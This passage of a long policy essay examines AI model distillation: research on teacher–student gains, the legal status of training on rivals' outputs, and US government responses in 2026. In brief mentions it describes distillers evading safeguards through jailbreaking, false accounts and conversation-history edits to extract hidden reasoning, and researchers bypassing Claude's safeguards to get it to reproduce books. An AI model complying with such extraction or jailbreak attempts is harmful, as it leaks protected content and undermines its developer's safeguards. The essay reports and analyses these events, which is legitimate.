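| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |

The larger student, with about a twentieth of its teacher's parameters, achieved about nine-tenths of the teacher's score in mathematics and a slightly smaller share in science and programming. The 7B student fell much further behind, especially in programming. These results suggest that a small model can gain far more from training with a strong teacher than from training without one.

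In *s1* (2025), a Stanford group led by Niklas Muennighoff trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, a closed model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The Qwen model had solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and solved 15 afterward, while Gemini solved 18. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen probably had most of the ability already and learned from Gemini to reason at greater length. The researchers later replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of R1, whose weights are public, and got a better model.

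The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for reasoning. They found that QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond. In an Interconnects conversation with the analyst Florian Brand, Lambert says that many people have since tried stronger teachers without success, and that nobody knows why.

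Factual knowledge also transfers less easily than method. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its knowledge.

These experiments used small student models that had much to learn. A laboratory like Moonshot already has a model close to the frontier and would get less from each example. Comparing two otherwise identical large models, one trained with Claude's outputs and one without, would settle the question. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a comparison, because the developer would have to explain how it got the outputs.

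### A small boost or a free ride

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. He thinks its main use is early in post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on general text. A developer uses a rival's reasoning and answers to get a model started on a new kind of task. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which a developer can't buy from anyone. Even with the rival's examples, someone still has to invent problems that are hard enough and can't be solved by cheating.

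Lambert estimates that distilling a closed model can gain a Chinese laboratory "a few months on a specific domain", such as a field of physics where American models are far ahead. Brand agrees that the boost is real but smaller than many people think. Both rely mostly on public research. The closed laboratories and US officials may know more than they have published.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a rival's model can grade the student model's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert replies that a large training run includes tens of millions of attempts. Sending them all to a model like Fable would be slow and very expensive, and the grades might be no better than those from one of the laboratory's own models.

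Others call distillation free-riding because one company pays to develop a new ability and its competitors copy it cheaply. Anthropic says that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. This doesn't really contradict Lambert, who is mostly discussing the quality of the final model. A laboratory can free-ride on another's spending even if it would have reached the same scores without help. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) gives the example of Chinese laboratories, which could hire experts at home to write training examples but prefer to distil because it is vastly cheaper. Beren's own American company, Zyphra, also prefers to use models rather than people for this.

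The best test of how much distillation helps a laboratory is how it fares after losing access to rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards during 2026, and Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, fell behind schedule with its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on the safeguards. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, so the safeguards may have delayed it by about a month. New American chip rules could delay it further. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, smaller model.

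This is one person's account of one company, but it fits the prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing distillation would be "a temporary setback for some labs", mainly the independent ones. Moonshot does not seem to have suffered much. By Raschka's measure, its Kimi K3.1 Pro came out closer to the best closed models than K3 had. Fedasiuk, who wants the US to punish Chinese labs for fraud, also expects that stopping them from distilling "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

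### Where Kimi K3 still lagged

In July the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the ability of Moonshot's K3 to carry out cyberattacks and found it well behind the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If Moonshot had simply copied Fable, K3 should have been about as good as those models at most things.

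One test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measured how far they got in exploiting each one. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, which scored 24%. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

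The results are preliminary, and the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers, so that the models would not refuse requests. This may be why The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain the gap, since a developer can't train a model on answers that another model refuses to give. K3 also lagged in biology, where closed models refuse many requests too. According to Transformer, the nonprofit SecureBio put K3 about 8.1 months behind closed models in biology, more than twice its overall lag on Raschka's index.

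But Moonshot may also have neglected hacking and biology because its customers mostly pay for programming and office work. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Moonshot did not get Fable's full range of abilities by distilling it.

### What American developers would gain

An American developer who could lawfully distil Claude or GPT would probably gain something like what Lambert describes: a few months in a field where the closed models are far ahead, and very little in ordinary mathematics or programming. The best American open model is about six months behind the best closed ones overall. A gain in one field wouldn't close that gap, although several such gains might narrow it.

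The gain would also be smaller than a comparison with having no teacher model suggests, because American developers already have good teachers. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* reports that Thinking Machines used examples from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, and describes this as a legal way for a Western laboratory to learn from a Chinese model. If Kimi did learn from Claude, some of Claude's capabilities have already reached American developers through Kimi.

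Lambert says that if distillation were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by distilling it. By December, no American open model had caught up with Moonshot's newest one.

Developers with little computing power would gain most. They could pay a closed laboratory for only the training examples they need, instead of buying processors to generate their own. Interconnects cites this as one reason Chinese laboratories, which can't get enough chips, rely on distillation. Startups and universities are also short of computing power, but Meta isn't.

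Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, not overtake. This limit matters less for Zuckerberg's goal of having American models lead among open models, since they only need to pass the Chinese ones. But a company in Beijing that ignores the terms of service can train on the same outputs. Distillation would therefore remove a disadvantage for American developers, who would still have to do the rest of model development better than Moonshot does.

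The evidence therefore suggests that freedom to distil closed models would help some American developers, mainly small ones, catch up faster, but it doesn't support Zuckerberg's much stronger claim that the country can't lead without that freedom.

### How closed laboratories might respond

The usual objection to lawful distillation is that it would discourage investment. A closed laboratory spends billions on a new model and earns the money back while it is ahead. If competitors catch up sooner, it earns less. Ball made a broader version of this argument about K3, saying that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models and so slow progress. Zuckerberg cannot easily dismiss this argument, because he called a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in the same essay.

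There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August, roughly double its level at the end of 2025, according to Transformer. Chinese laboratories were allegedly distilling American models on an industrial scale during that period. Lawful distillation could have a larger effect, because American competitors with far more money could then do it openly. But if distillation gains developers only a few months in a few fields, the closed laboratories would keep most of their lead, and therefore most of their reason to invest.

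Leading developers are more likely to restrict access to their models, as they have already begun to do. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, which Lambert thinks was probably to prevent distillation. Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. It also now checks educational, startup and security-research accounts more strictly because fraudsters often used them. The legitimate users of these accounts are among those who would benefit most from lawful distillation.

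A laboratory could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products. Lambert thought in February that no leading company would soon risk withdrawing its programming interface, because so many customers depend on it. Companies are more likely to hold back their newest models for a few months while selling access to the previous ones. If Congress made it lawful to train on a closed model's answers but let companies choose which answers to sell, American open developers might be able to distil only models that were no longer the best.

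## The principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe"

Even if distilling a rival's model gains a developer only a few months, the developer may still be entitled to do it. Zuckerberg rests this claim on one principle, that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He doesn't explain how a rule about people comes to cover AI models, but the argument seems to be:

1. All AI models derive from human knowledge.
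2. People may learn from anything they can observe.
3. Training a model is learning in the same sense.
4. The law should therefore let developers train on anything they can observe, including other models' outputs.

He states the first two steps but not the third. Elsewhere in the essay, which is on Meta's site, he describes the ideal of liberal democracy as people starting with every right and giving up only some of their freedom for "the common good". On that view, anyone who wants to forbid a kind of learning has to justify the ban.

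### The argument from learning

The leading models learned from books, code and forum posts by millions of people, most of them unpaid. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, adds that the laboratories drew on open-source software and published research. If the laboratories could learn from everyone else but stop others from learning from them, a few companies would hold even more of the technology.

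Novels and drug patents, like AI models, derive from human knowledge. A novelist learns to write by reading other novelists and still owns the book they write. If drawing on earlier work weakened a claim to ownership, it would weaken the claims of the authors suing Meta as much as OpenAI's.

The second step is close to American law. Copyright leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law against copying a boat by making a mould from its hull. Moulding, much like distillation, was a cheap way to benefit from someone else's design work. But because the hull had no patent and was on public sale, the Court held that a state could not withdraw the design from public use. Congress could, and in 1998 it gave original hull designs ten years of protection.

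An older case had the opposite outcome. During the First World War, the International News Service copied Associated Press stories from public bulletin boards and early newspaper editions, then sold the news to its own papers. The Supreme Court ruled against the service in 1918 because it was a competitor profiting from reporting it had not paid for. Only a few states still apply this rule, mostly to very fresh news, but the case shows that American courts have not always let companies use whatever they can observe.

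The third step is the most disputed. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to a student attending all of a brilliant professor's public lectures. The student takes no files from the professor, just as the distiller takes no code or weights from the teacher model. Hinton's experiment with handwritten digits supports the comparison, since the student model learned to recognise a 3 without training on an image of one.

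Unlike a person reading a newspaper, though, a developer has to copy it to train a model on it. Models also sometimes retain text they were trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to output entire books almost word for word. A person who memorised a novel and published it from memory would infringe copyright, so even a perfect analogy with human learning wouldn't excuse this kind of output.

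Scale is another difference. The freedom to learn developed when every learner was a person, who took years to learn a trade and could then do only one person's work. Chhabria made this point about novels when he rejected the comparison between a model and a class of schoolchildren. It also applies to distillation, because a student model can serve millions of its teacher's customers. Zuckerberg could answer that the law usually lets cheaper methods compete, as it did with the boat moulds. I think that is a good answer for a court, which must apply existing law, but it doesn't show what law Congress should write.

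Observing something also doesn't release anyone from a promise. A chef may eat at a rival's restaurant and recreate the dish at home. But if the chef got into the kitchen by signing a confidentiality agreement, or by posing as a health inspector, the rival can object to the broken agreement or the deception, even if chefs are free to learn from each other's food. Zuckerberg's own account of liberty allows for this, since people can agree to restrict their freedom.

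### Who owns a model's answers

American copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, when it refused to let a computer scientist register a picture with his AI system as the author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone generally don't make a person the author of what a model produces. The Office also rejected arguments that international competition, including foreign distillation of American models, required a change in the law, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

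OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably hold no copyright in the answers that distillers collect. If anyone does, the distiller has a better claim, having written the prompts. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) also finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright. An exception is when an answer repeats a protected work. If Claude recites a chapter of a novel, the novelist still holds the copyright in the chapter, and a developer who trains on it faces the same copyright questions as one who copied it from the book.

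The objection about copying is therefore much weaker for distillation than for training on books. But the objection about contracts is weaker for books, because most authors sell them without asking the reader to promise anything.

### Whether the terms of service bind

A developer who opens an account and clicks "accept" has usually made a contract, but the clause against training rival models may be unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts may treat the clause as an attempt to create by contract a right that federal copyright law withholds. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law displaces conflicting state law, including contract law.

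Courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to restrict the use of material it holds no copyright in. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, though nobody can own a copyright in phone numbers. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim against Google by Genius, a website whose terms forbade copying its song lyrics. Genius had hidden a pattern of apostrophes in its transcriptions and found the same pattern in Google's search results. But Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law displaced its contract claim.

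Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. Lawyers call this privity, and Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists it with pre-emption among the limits on these clauses. Henderson and Lemley write that the terms don't "run with" the output, so they don't bind a competitor who finds a customer's answers online. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open could have a similar weakness. If nobody owns a copyright in weights, Meta may have no claim against a person who gets a copy from someone else and never accepts the licence.

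The vendor would also have difficulty proving damages, which courts normally set at what it would have earned if the customer had kept the promise. It would have to separate the sales it lost because the competitor trained on its model's answers from those it lost because the competitor had good engineers. In most cases, there is too little evidence of how much distillation helps to do that. Henderson and Lemley found at the end of 2024 that AI developers had suspended some accounts but had not sued anyone for damages or an injunction under these terms.

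A dispute over ordinary software shows that damages can still be large. World Programming, a British company, bought a cheap learning edition of the statistics program SAS, studied how it behaved, and wrote a competing program. The licence forbade reverse engineering and commercial use. In 2012 the European Union's top court held that a licensed user may observe and study a program to work out the ideas behind it, whatever the contract says. In the United States, a jury found that World Programming had broken the licence and lied when it accepted terms it meant to break. In 2017 an appeals court upheld damages of $79 million, triple the actual loss because of the deception. An English court later refused to enforce the judgment.

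World Programming did roughly what Zuckerberg defends, and courts in the two legal systems reached opposite conclusions. The American result should worry a developer who accepts OpenAI's terms while planning to ignore them.

### When access becomes a crime

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. For years prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the law. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department forbade such searches, but he was allowed to use the database, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his access. It compared access to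 a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

Anyone can view public pages without logging in, which is why hiQ won against LinkedIn on access before losing on the contract. hiQ's contractors had also used false LinkedIn accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment to end the case.

Facebook itself won the leading case on what happens after a website's owner withdraws permission. Power Ventures ran a site that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place, and Facebook users gave it permission to log in for them. In December 2008 Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2016 that the users' permission had been enough at first, but that Power broke the hacking law by continuing after the letter.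 Facebook eventually received about $80,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Together these cases suggest that a developer who distils Claude through one honestly opened account breaks a contract but probably not criminal law. A developer who returns under a new name after Anthropic has closed the account is in much the same position as Power. Sokhansanj thinks the hacking law could apply to such evasion, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to obtain protected records.

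Lying to open the accounts might also be wire fraud, even if the distiller paid its bills. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction of a painting contractor who had lied to win public work, although the customer got the paint job it paid for. But prosecutors must show that the liar obtained money or property, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers qualify.

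### When an answer is a trade secret

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Federal law forbids acquiring one by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, recalls asking a panel of trade-secret specialists in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several of them laughed. Most would take the question seriously now, but lawyers still disagree about whether reverse engineering ChatGPT is permitted. The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that it was unclear whether distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

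Trade secret law is hard to apply to distillation because a laboratory sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on European law, considers it a stretch to call such outputs secret. The best reply, set out in Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, is that the secret is the model's ability as a whole, which no single answer reveals. On this theory, distillation differs from taking apart a purchased machine because the distiller reconstructs something the laboratory deliberately kept back, rather than examining what it sold.

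*Compulife v. Newman* gives that theory some support. A federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over a competitor's mass collection of life insurance quotes, even though anyone could get a single quote online. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not apply to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. A distiller does not retrieve a database that the laboratory had stored.

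The claim would be stronger if a distiller tricked a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, which the laboratory does try to keep secret. Sokhansanj, writing in July, saw no evidence that anyone was obtaining full hidden reasoning. The research published in August on closed models' reasoning traces makes that less certain.

### Five hard cases

Taken literally, Zuckerberg's principle would let a developer train on pirated books, since anyone with an internet connection can find them in a shadow library. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how much the source of a copy matters, but neither thought that being able to find a book settled the question. The *Bartz* settlement sensibly treats taking books and learning from them separately, since Anthropic had to pay for the books and give up the files but could keep its models.

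The principle is strongest for public web pages, because their owners show them to everyone and usually haven't bound visitors to terms a court would enforce. If the text is copyrighted, whether developers may train on it depends on fair use. If a page contains only answers copied from ChatGPT, OpenAI has almost no legal means of stopping a developer from training on them.

**A paid account used against its terms** is a harder case. The developer can observe the answers only because it promised not to train a competing model on them. If courts enforce the promise, the developer owes damages, but it has not stolen anything. Most people have broken some website's terms, and Sokhansanj warns that the concept of theft would have no limit if every broken term counted.

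Observing a model through false accounts is different because its owner would have refused access if it had known who was asking. Anthropic says it found about 24,000 such accounts. Defending what Anthropic describes would require a right to lie in order to observe, which Zuckerberg doesn't claim and almost nobody would accept.

**A model distilled from a distilled model** raises the question of whether its developer is responsible for how the earlier developer obtained its training data. Inkling, which learned partly from Kimi, may be such a model if Moonshot obtained answers from Claude by fraud, as Anthropic alleges. But Thinking Machines made no promise to Anthropic by downloading Kimi. A rule that covered indirect use of Claude's outputs would also apply to any developer whose web data contained a few of Claude's answers, which by now probably means all developers. The answer would change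 if the first developer were only a front for the second, or if the second had paid the first to break its contract. Trade-secret law can also apply to someone who knowingly uses a secret that another person obtained improperly, but the information would have to be a secret.

### Whether the closed laboratories are consistent

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their training on other people's work as fair use, and both forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also makes closed models, testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Sokhansanj quotes him as saying that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Henderson and Lemley mention a report that a researcher left Google because it had trained on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied. They also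 mention a report that OpenAI had trained on YouTube videos.

The laboratories' best reply is that the two positions concern different areas of law. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, whereas customers have agreed to a contract, so a laboratory can consistently rely on both. This reply works well for books the laboratories bought, but less well for websites whose owners also published terms against automated collection, such as Reddit, which is suing Anthropic.

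A laboratory could also argue that distillation produces a direct substitute for its product, while training on a novel doesn't produce a direct substitute for the novel. The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross gives this argument some support. But authors say that models flood their market with substitutes too, and the laboratories deny that the law should recognise such competition as a harm. The laboratories can't easily claim market harm from distillers while dismissing the same claim from novelists.

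Their complaint about fraud is valid whether or not they licensed all their training data. It justifies a rule against false accounts, but not a rule against a startup that gives its real name and pays full price.

### Whether Meta is consistent

Meta's terms for developers who pay to use its closed models contain the same ban as its competitors' terms. A copy dated 5 August 2026, five days before the essay, forbids these developers to use the service or its outputs to "train, fine-tune, distill, or otherwise improve or create" any model that competes with Meta's. ConductAtlas's comparison with the July version shows that Meta had just widened the ban to cover helping others to do this and competing products of any kind. The terms also forbid using systematic queries to reconstruct a model. Customers may use the outputs to evaluate their own systems, and Meta can authorise other uses in writing.

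Under the same terms, customers own their outputs, but Meta may train its models on anything that passes through its discounted tier, including prompts and answers. It promises not to do this on the standard tier. Customers on the discounted tier therefore let Meta learn from them but may not use their outputs to train a competitor.

Meta is equally protective of its social networks. Facebook's terms forbid automated data collection without permission, and Meta has refused to let Apple collect Facebook pages for AI training, according to Henderson and Lemley. In 2023 Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs for allegedly using more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect information about Facebook users. Meta also sued Bright Data for scraping, and during that case it emerged that Meta had paid Bright Data to collect data from other companies' websites.

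Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, agreed with most of what Zuckerberg wrote about open models but called him the wrong messenger. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Masnick wrote that anyone who tried to build on Facebook risked being sued out of business, and linked to the Power Ventures ruling.

Meta has some good replies. Users' profiles contain personal information, and a company that let anyone harvest them would rightly face complaints about privacy. Meta also lets anyone, including competitors, train on Muse Glimmer's outputs, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows for its leading models. Zuckerberg could also say he is asking the government not to forbid distillation, which is compatible with letting each company set terms for its own service.

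That last reply is coherent, but under it American open developers would not get most of what they would want from the principle. Contracts keep honest American startups from distilling Claude, and those contracts would all stay in force, as would Meta's. If Zuckerberg means that the freedom to learn should override such contracts, Meta could start by removing the clause from its own.

### A narrower principle

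A version of the principle that works in the hard cases would let a developer train on anything it obtained lawfully and honestly, subject to valid promises it has made itself, and would hold it responsible if its model reproduces protected work. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee (2026) similarly ties the legal stakes to how the developer got access to the teacher model and which limits governed that access. Sokhansanj also wants policy to target fraudulent access and evasion, without creating new property rights in outputs.

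This principle would let American developers:

- buy books and scan them, if fair use covers the training;
- collect public web pages on the same condition, including pages with chatbot answers on them;
- distil Chinese or American open models whose licences allow it;
- distil a model that may itself have learned from a closed one, provided they had no part in any fraud.

The principle would not excuse pirated downloads or false accounts. If the relevant clause in the terms held up in court, an honest customer who broke it would face a claim for damages but not prosecution.

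The hardest remaining question is whether the clause should be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley see good reasons not to enforce many such terms, which can restrict competition and discourage research. But a laboratory that can't rely on a contract has more reason to withhold its best model from customers. Congress could adopt a rule like the European one that protected World Programming, which gives lawful users a right to study how a program behaves that no contract can remove. The European rule covers working out a program's ideas, so Congress would have to go further to protect training on millions of answers. Such a law would give Zuckerberg's principle legal force against OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would also void the ban in Meta's terms.

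## How the White House and Congress have responded

No official or member of Congress appears to have answered Zuckerberg's essay by name. On 10 August, the day the essay came out, Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Zuckerberg and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about companies losing control of their models. He threatened legislation to pause AI development if they did not act themselves. The letter was probably not a reply to the essay, since the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) was online by 11:04 that morning.

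Zuckerberg has access to the White House. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that he helped shape the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Trump on 29 September. According to a source, he began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. But on training data, distillation and foreign open models, his only answer has been the actions of officials and legislators, who had settled much of their approach before August.

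### The April memorandum on distillation

Officials were complaining about distillation long before Kimi K3. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI made a similar charge in a letter to lawmakers and argued against letting China build up "autocratic AI" with repackaged American technology. Anthropic published its own accusations that month.

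On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios runs, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting the capabilities of leading American models on an industrial scale. It said they used coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording prompts so that a model ignores its safeguards.

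The office conceded that distilled models fall short of the originals' full performance. But it argued that they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that a distiller can leave out the originals' safeguards. The complaint is therefore mostly about free-riding and safety, and is compatible with Lambert's estimate that distillation gains a laboratory only a few months in a given field.

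The instructions are mild for such a serious charge. The administration would:

- tell American AI companies what it knows about the campaigns and who runs them;
- help the companies coordinate their defences;
- work with them on ways to detect and stop distillation;
- explore how to hold the foreign distillers accountable.

The second of these has some practical value, because a distiller that loses its Claude accounts can move to GPT, and competitors that share information may worry about antitrust law. But the memorandum created no penalty and does not restrict what American developers may distil.

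In June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. The memorandum also covers protecting American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* (2026).

### The House bill against foreign distillers

Penalties were already before Congress. On 15 April two Michigan Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, had introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the person doing it meets at least one of three conditions:

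1. they get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
2. they use false or unauthorised credentials;
3. they break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model to train another.

The third condition does not require deception. Suppose a company in Lyon opens an account under its own name, pays full price and trains a chatbot on Claude's answers. It has broken a contract, and under this bill it has also carried out an "attack". The bill is aimed mainly at China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" covers any foreign person who conducts such an attack, wherever they are. An American startup that did the same would fall outside the definition and face only a breach-of-contract claim from Anthropic.

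The bill protects only closed models, so it does not cover distilling open-weight ones either. It also does not cover training that the owner's terms allow or the owner has approved. In an opening statement of principles, Huizenga and Moolenaar call authorised training "a legitimate research method".

This wording gives the owners of closed models considerable influence over who can be sanctioned. If a company widens the ban in its terms, more foreign customers count as attackers. Meta's closed Muse models would have the same protection as OpenAI's GPT, and it would cover the ban on training competitors that Meta widened five days before the essay.

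The State Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify foreign entities that had distilled American models without permission. It could infer their purpose from the number and pattern of their requests, whether they used several accounts, and whether the requests coincided with work on a new model. It would then publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

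A committee of several agencies would have to vote within 210 days on whether to put attackers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. But the vote would cover only attacks made after the 180-day assessment was finished. If the State Department took the full 180 days, officials would have 30 days to find a new attack. The campaigns Anthropic described in February would not trigger a vote. The president could still freeze the American property of companies that the assessment named for earlier attacks, though the bill doesn't require it.

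The House sent the bill to its Foreign Affairs Committee. In June Huizenga also offered the text as an amendment to a larger measure (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In that version the Commerce Department, which already manages the Entity List, would carry out the assessment. The bill was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) published *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* in a student journal at Brown University and urged the government to pass it.

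### What Kratsios and Bessent said in July

The administration set out its position most clearly when it accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) noted that the ownership of the data inside AI systems is itself contentious. In the same statement as the accusation, Kratsios defended legitimate distillation to make smaller, more efficient models, writing that it "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", according to Axios. He said "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology was unacceptable.

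Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when Chinese firms' covert distillation crosses into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, also accused Chinese companies of theft.

Applied to the kinds of distillation an American developer might want to do, the July position looks roughly like this:

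| Teacher model | Administration's position | What stands in an American developer's way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | Legitimate | Nothing |
| An open model whose licence allows it | Legitimate, though some officials regard Chinese models as stolen | Nothing |
| A closed model, with permission | Legitimate | The owner's price, or its refusal |
| A closed model, openly but against its terms | Unclear | The contract |
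| A closed model, through false accounts and on a large scale | Theft | The contract, and perhaps hacking and fraud law |

Less than three weeks later, Zuckerberg asked Washington to rethink its policy on distillation. He may have wanted developers to be free to distil their own models and open ones, which Kratsios had already agreed to, or Chinese companies to be free to distil Claude through false accounts, which the administration had refused. A new policy on the case in the table's fourth row would make the most difference to American open developers, but neither side has addressed it. According to Axios, the administration treats industrial-scale distillation that breaks an American company's terms as theft, even without fraud, but Kratsios himself used the word "covert".

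In August, no federal rule restricted distillation by Americans. Only the companies' contracts did, and no prominent federal proposal would override them.

The administration was less united on Chinese models that may have learned from American ones. Bessent spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models on them. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, objected to calling them tainted based on unproven allegations. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said doing so would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, because companies such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August. As an adviser, though, Sacks has less direct power than Bessent, whose department imposes sanctions.

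### Penalties threatened and imposed

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, such as chips, software and technical data. It does not in itself stop Americans from downloading a model the company has published. For example, the Commerce Department listed Z.AI, under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The company later released GLM-5.2, which anyone in the United States could run.

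Blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property, would go further because they generally bar Americans from doing business with that company. Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Moonshot, an American cloud company probably could not sign or pay under such an agreement. Individuals and small firms that already had the weights would be much less affected. Bessent's two threats therefore have quite different consequences for Zuckerberg's third request, that Americans keep access to foreign open models.

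In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation. By 15 October, the government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List for distillation or issued a comprehensive new policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

One reason may be that the companies were defending themselves. Zhou describes measures that Anthropic announced in October. The company stopped customers from editing the conversation history in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning, cut older models off from newer models' reasoning, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic says these steps reduced the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. It also says its new detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean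 up to 1,000 false alarms per million innocent cases. Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

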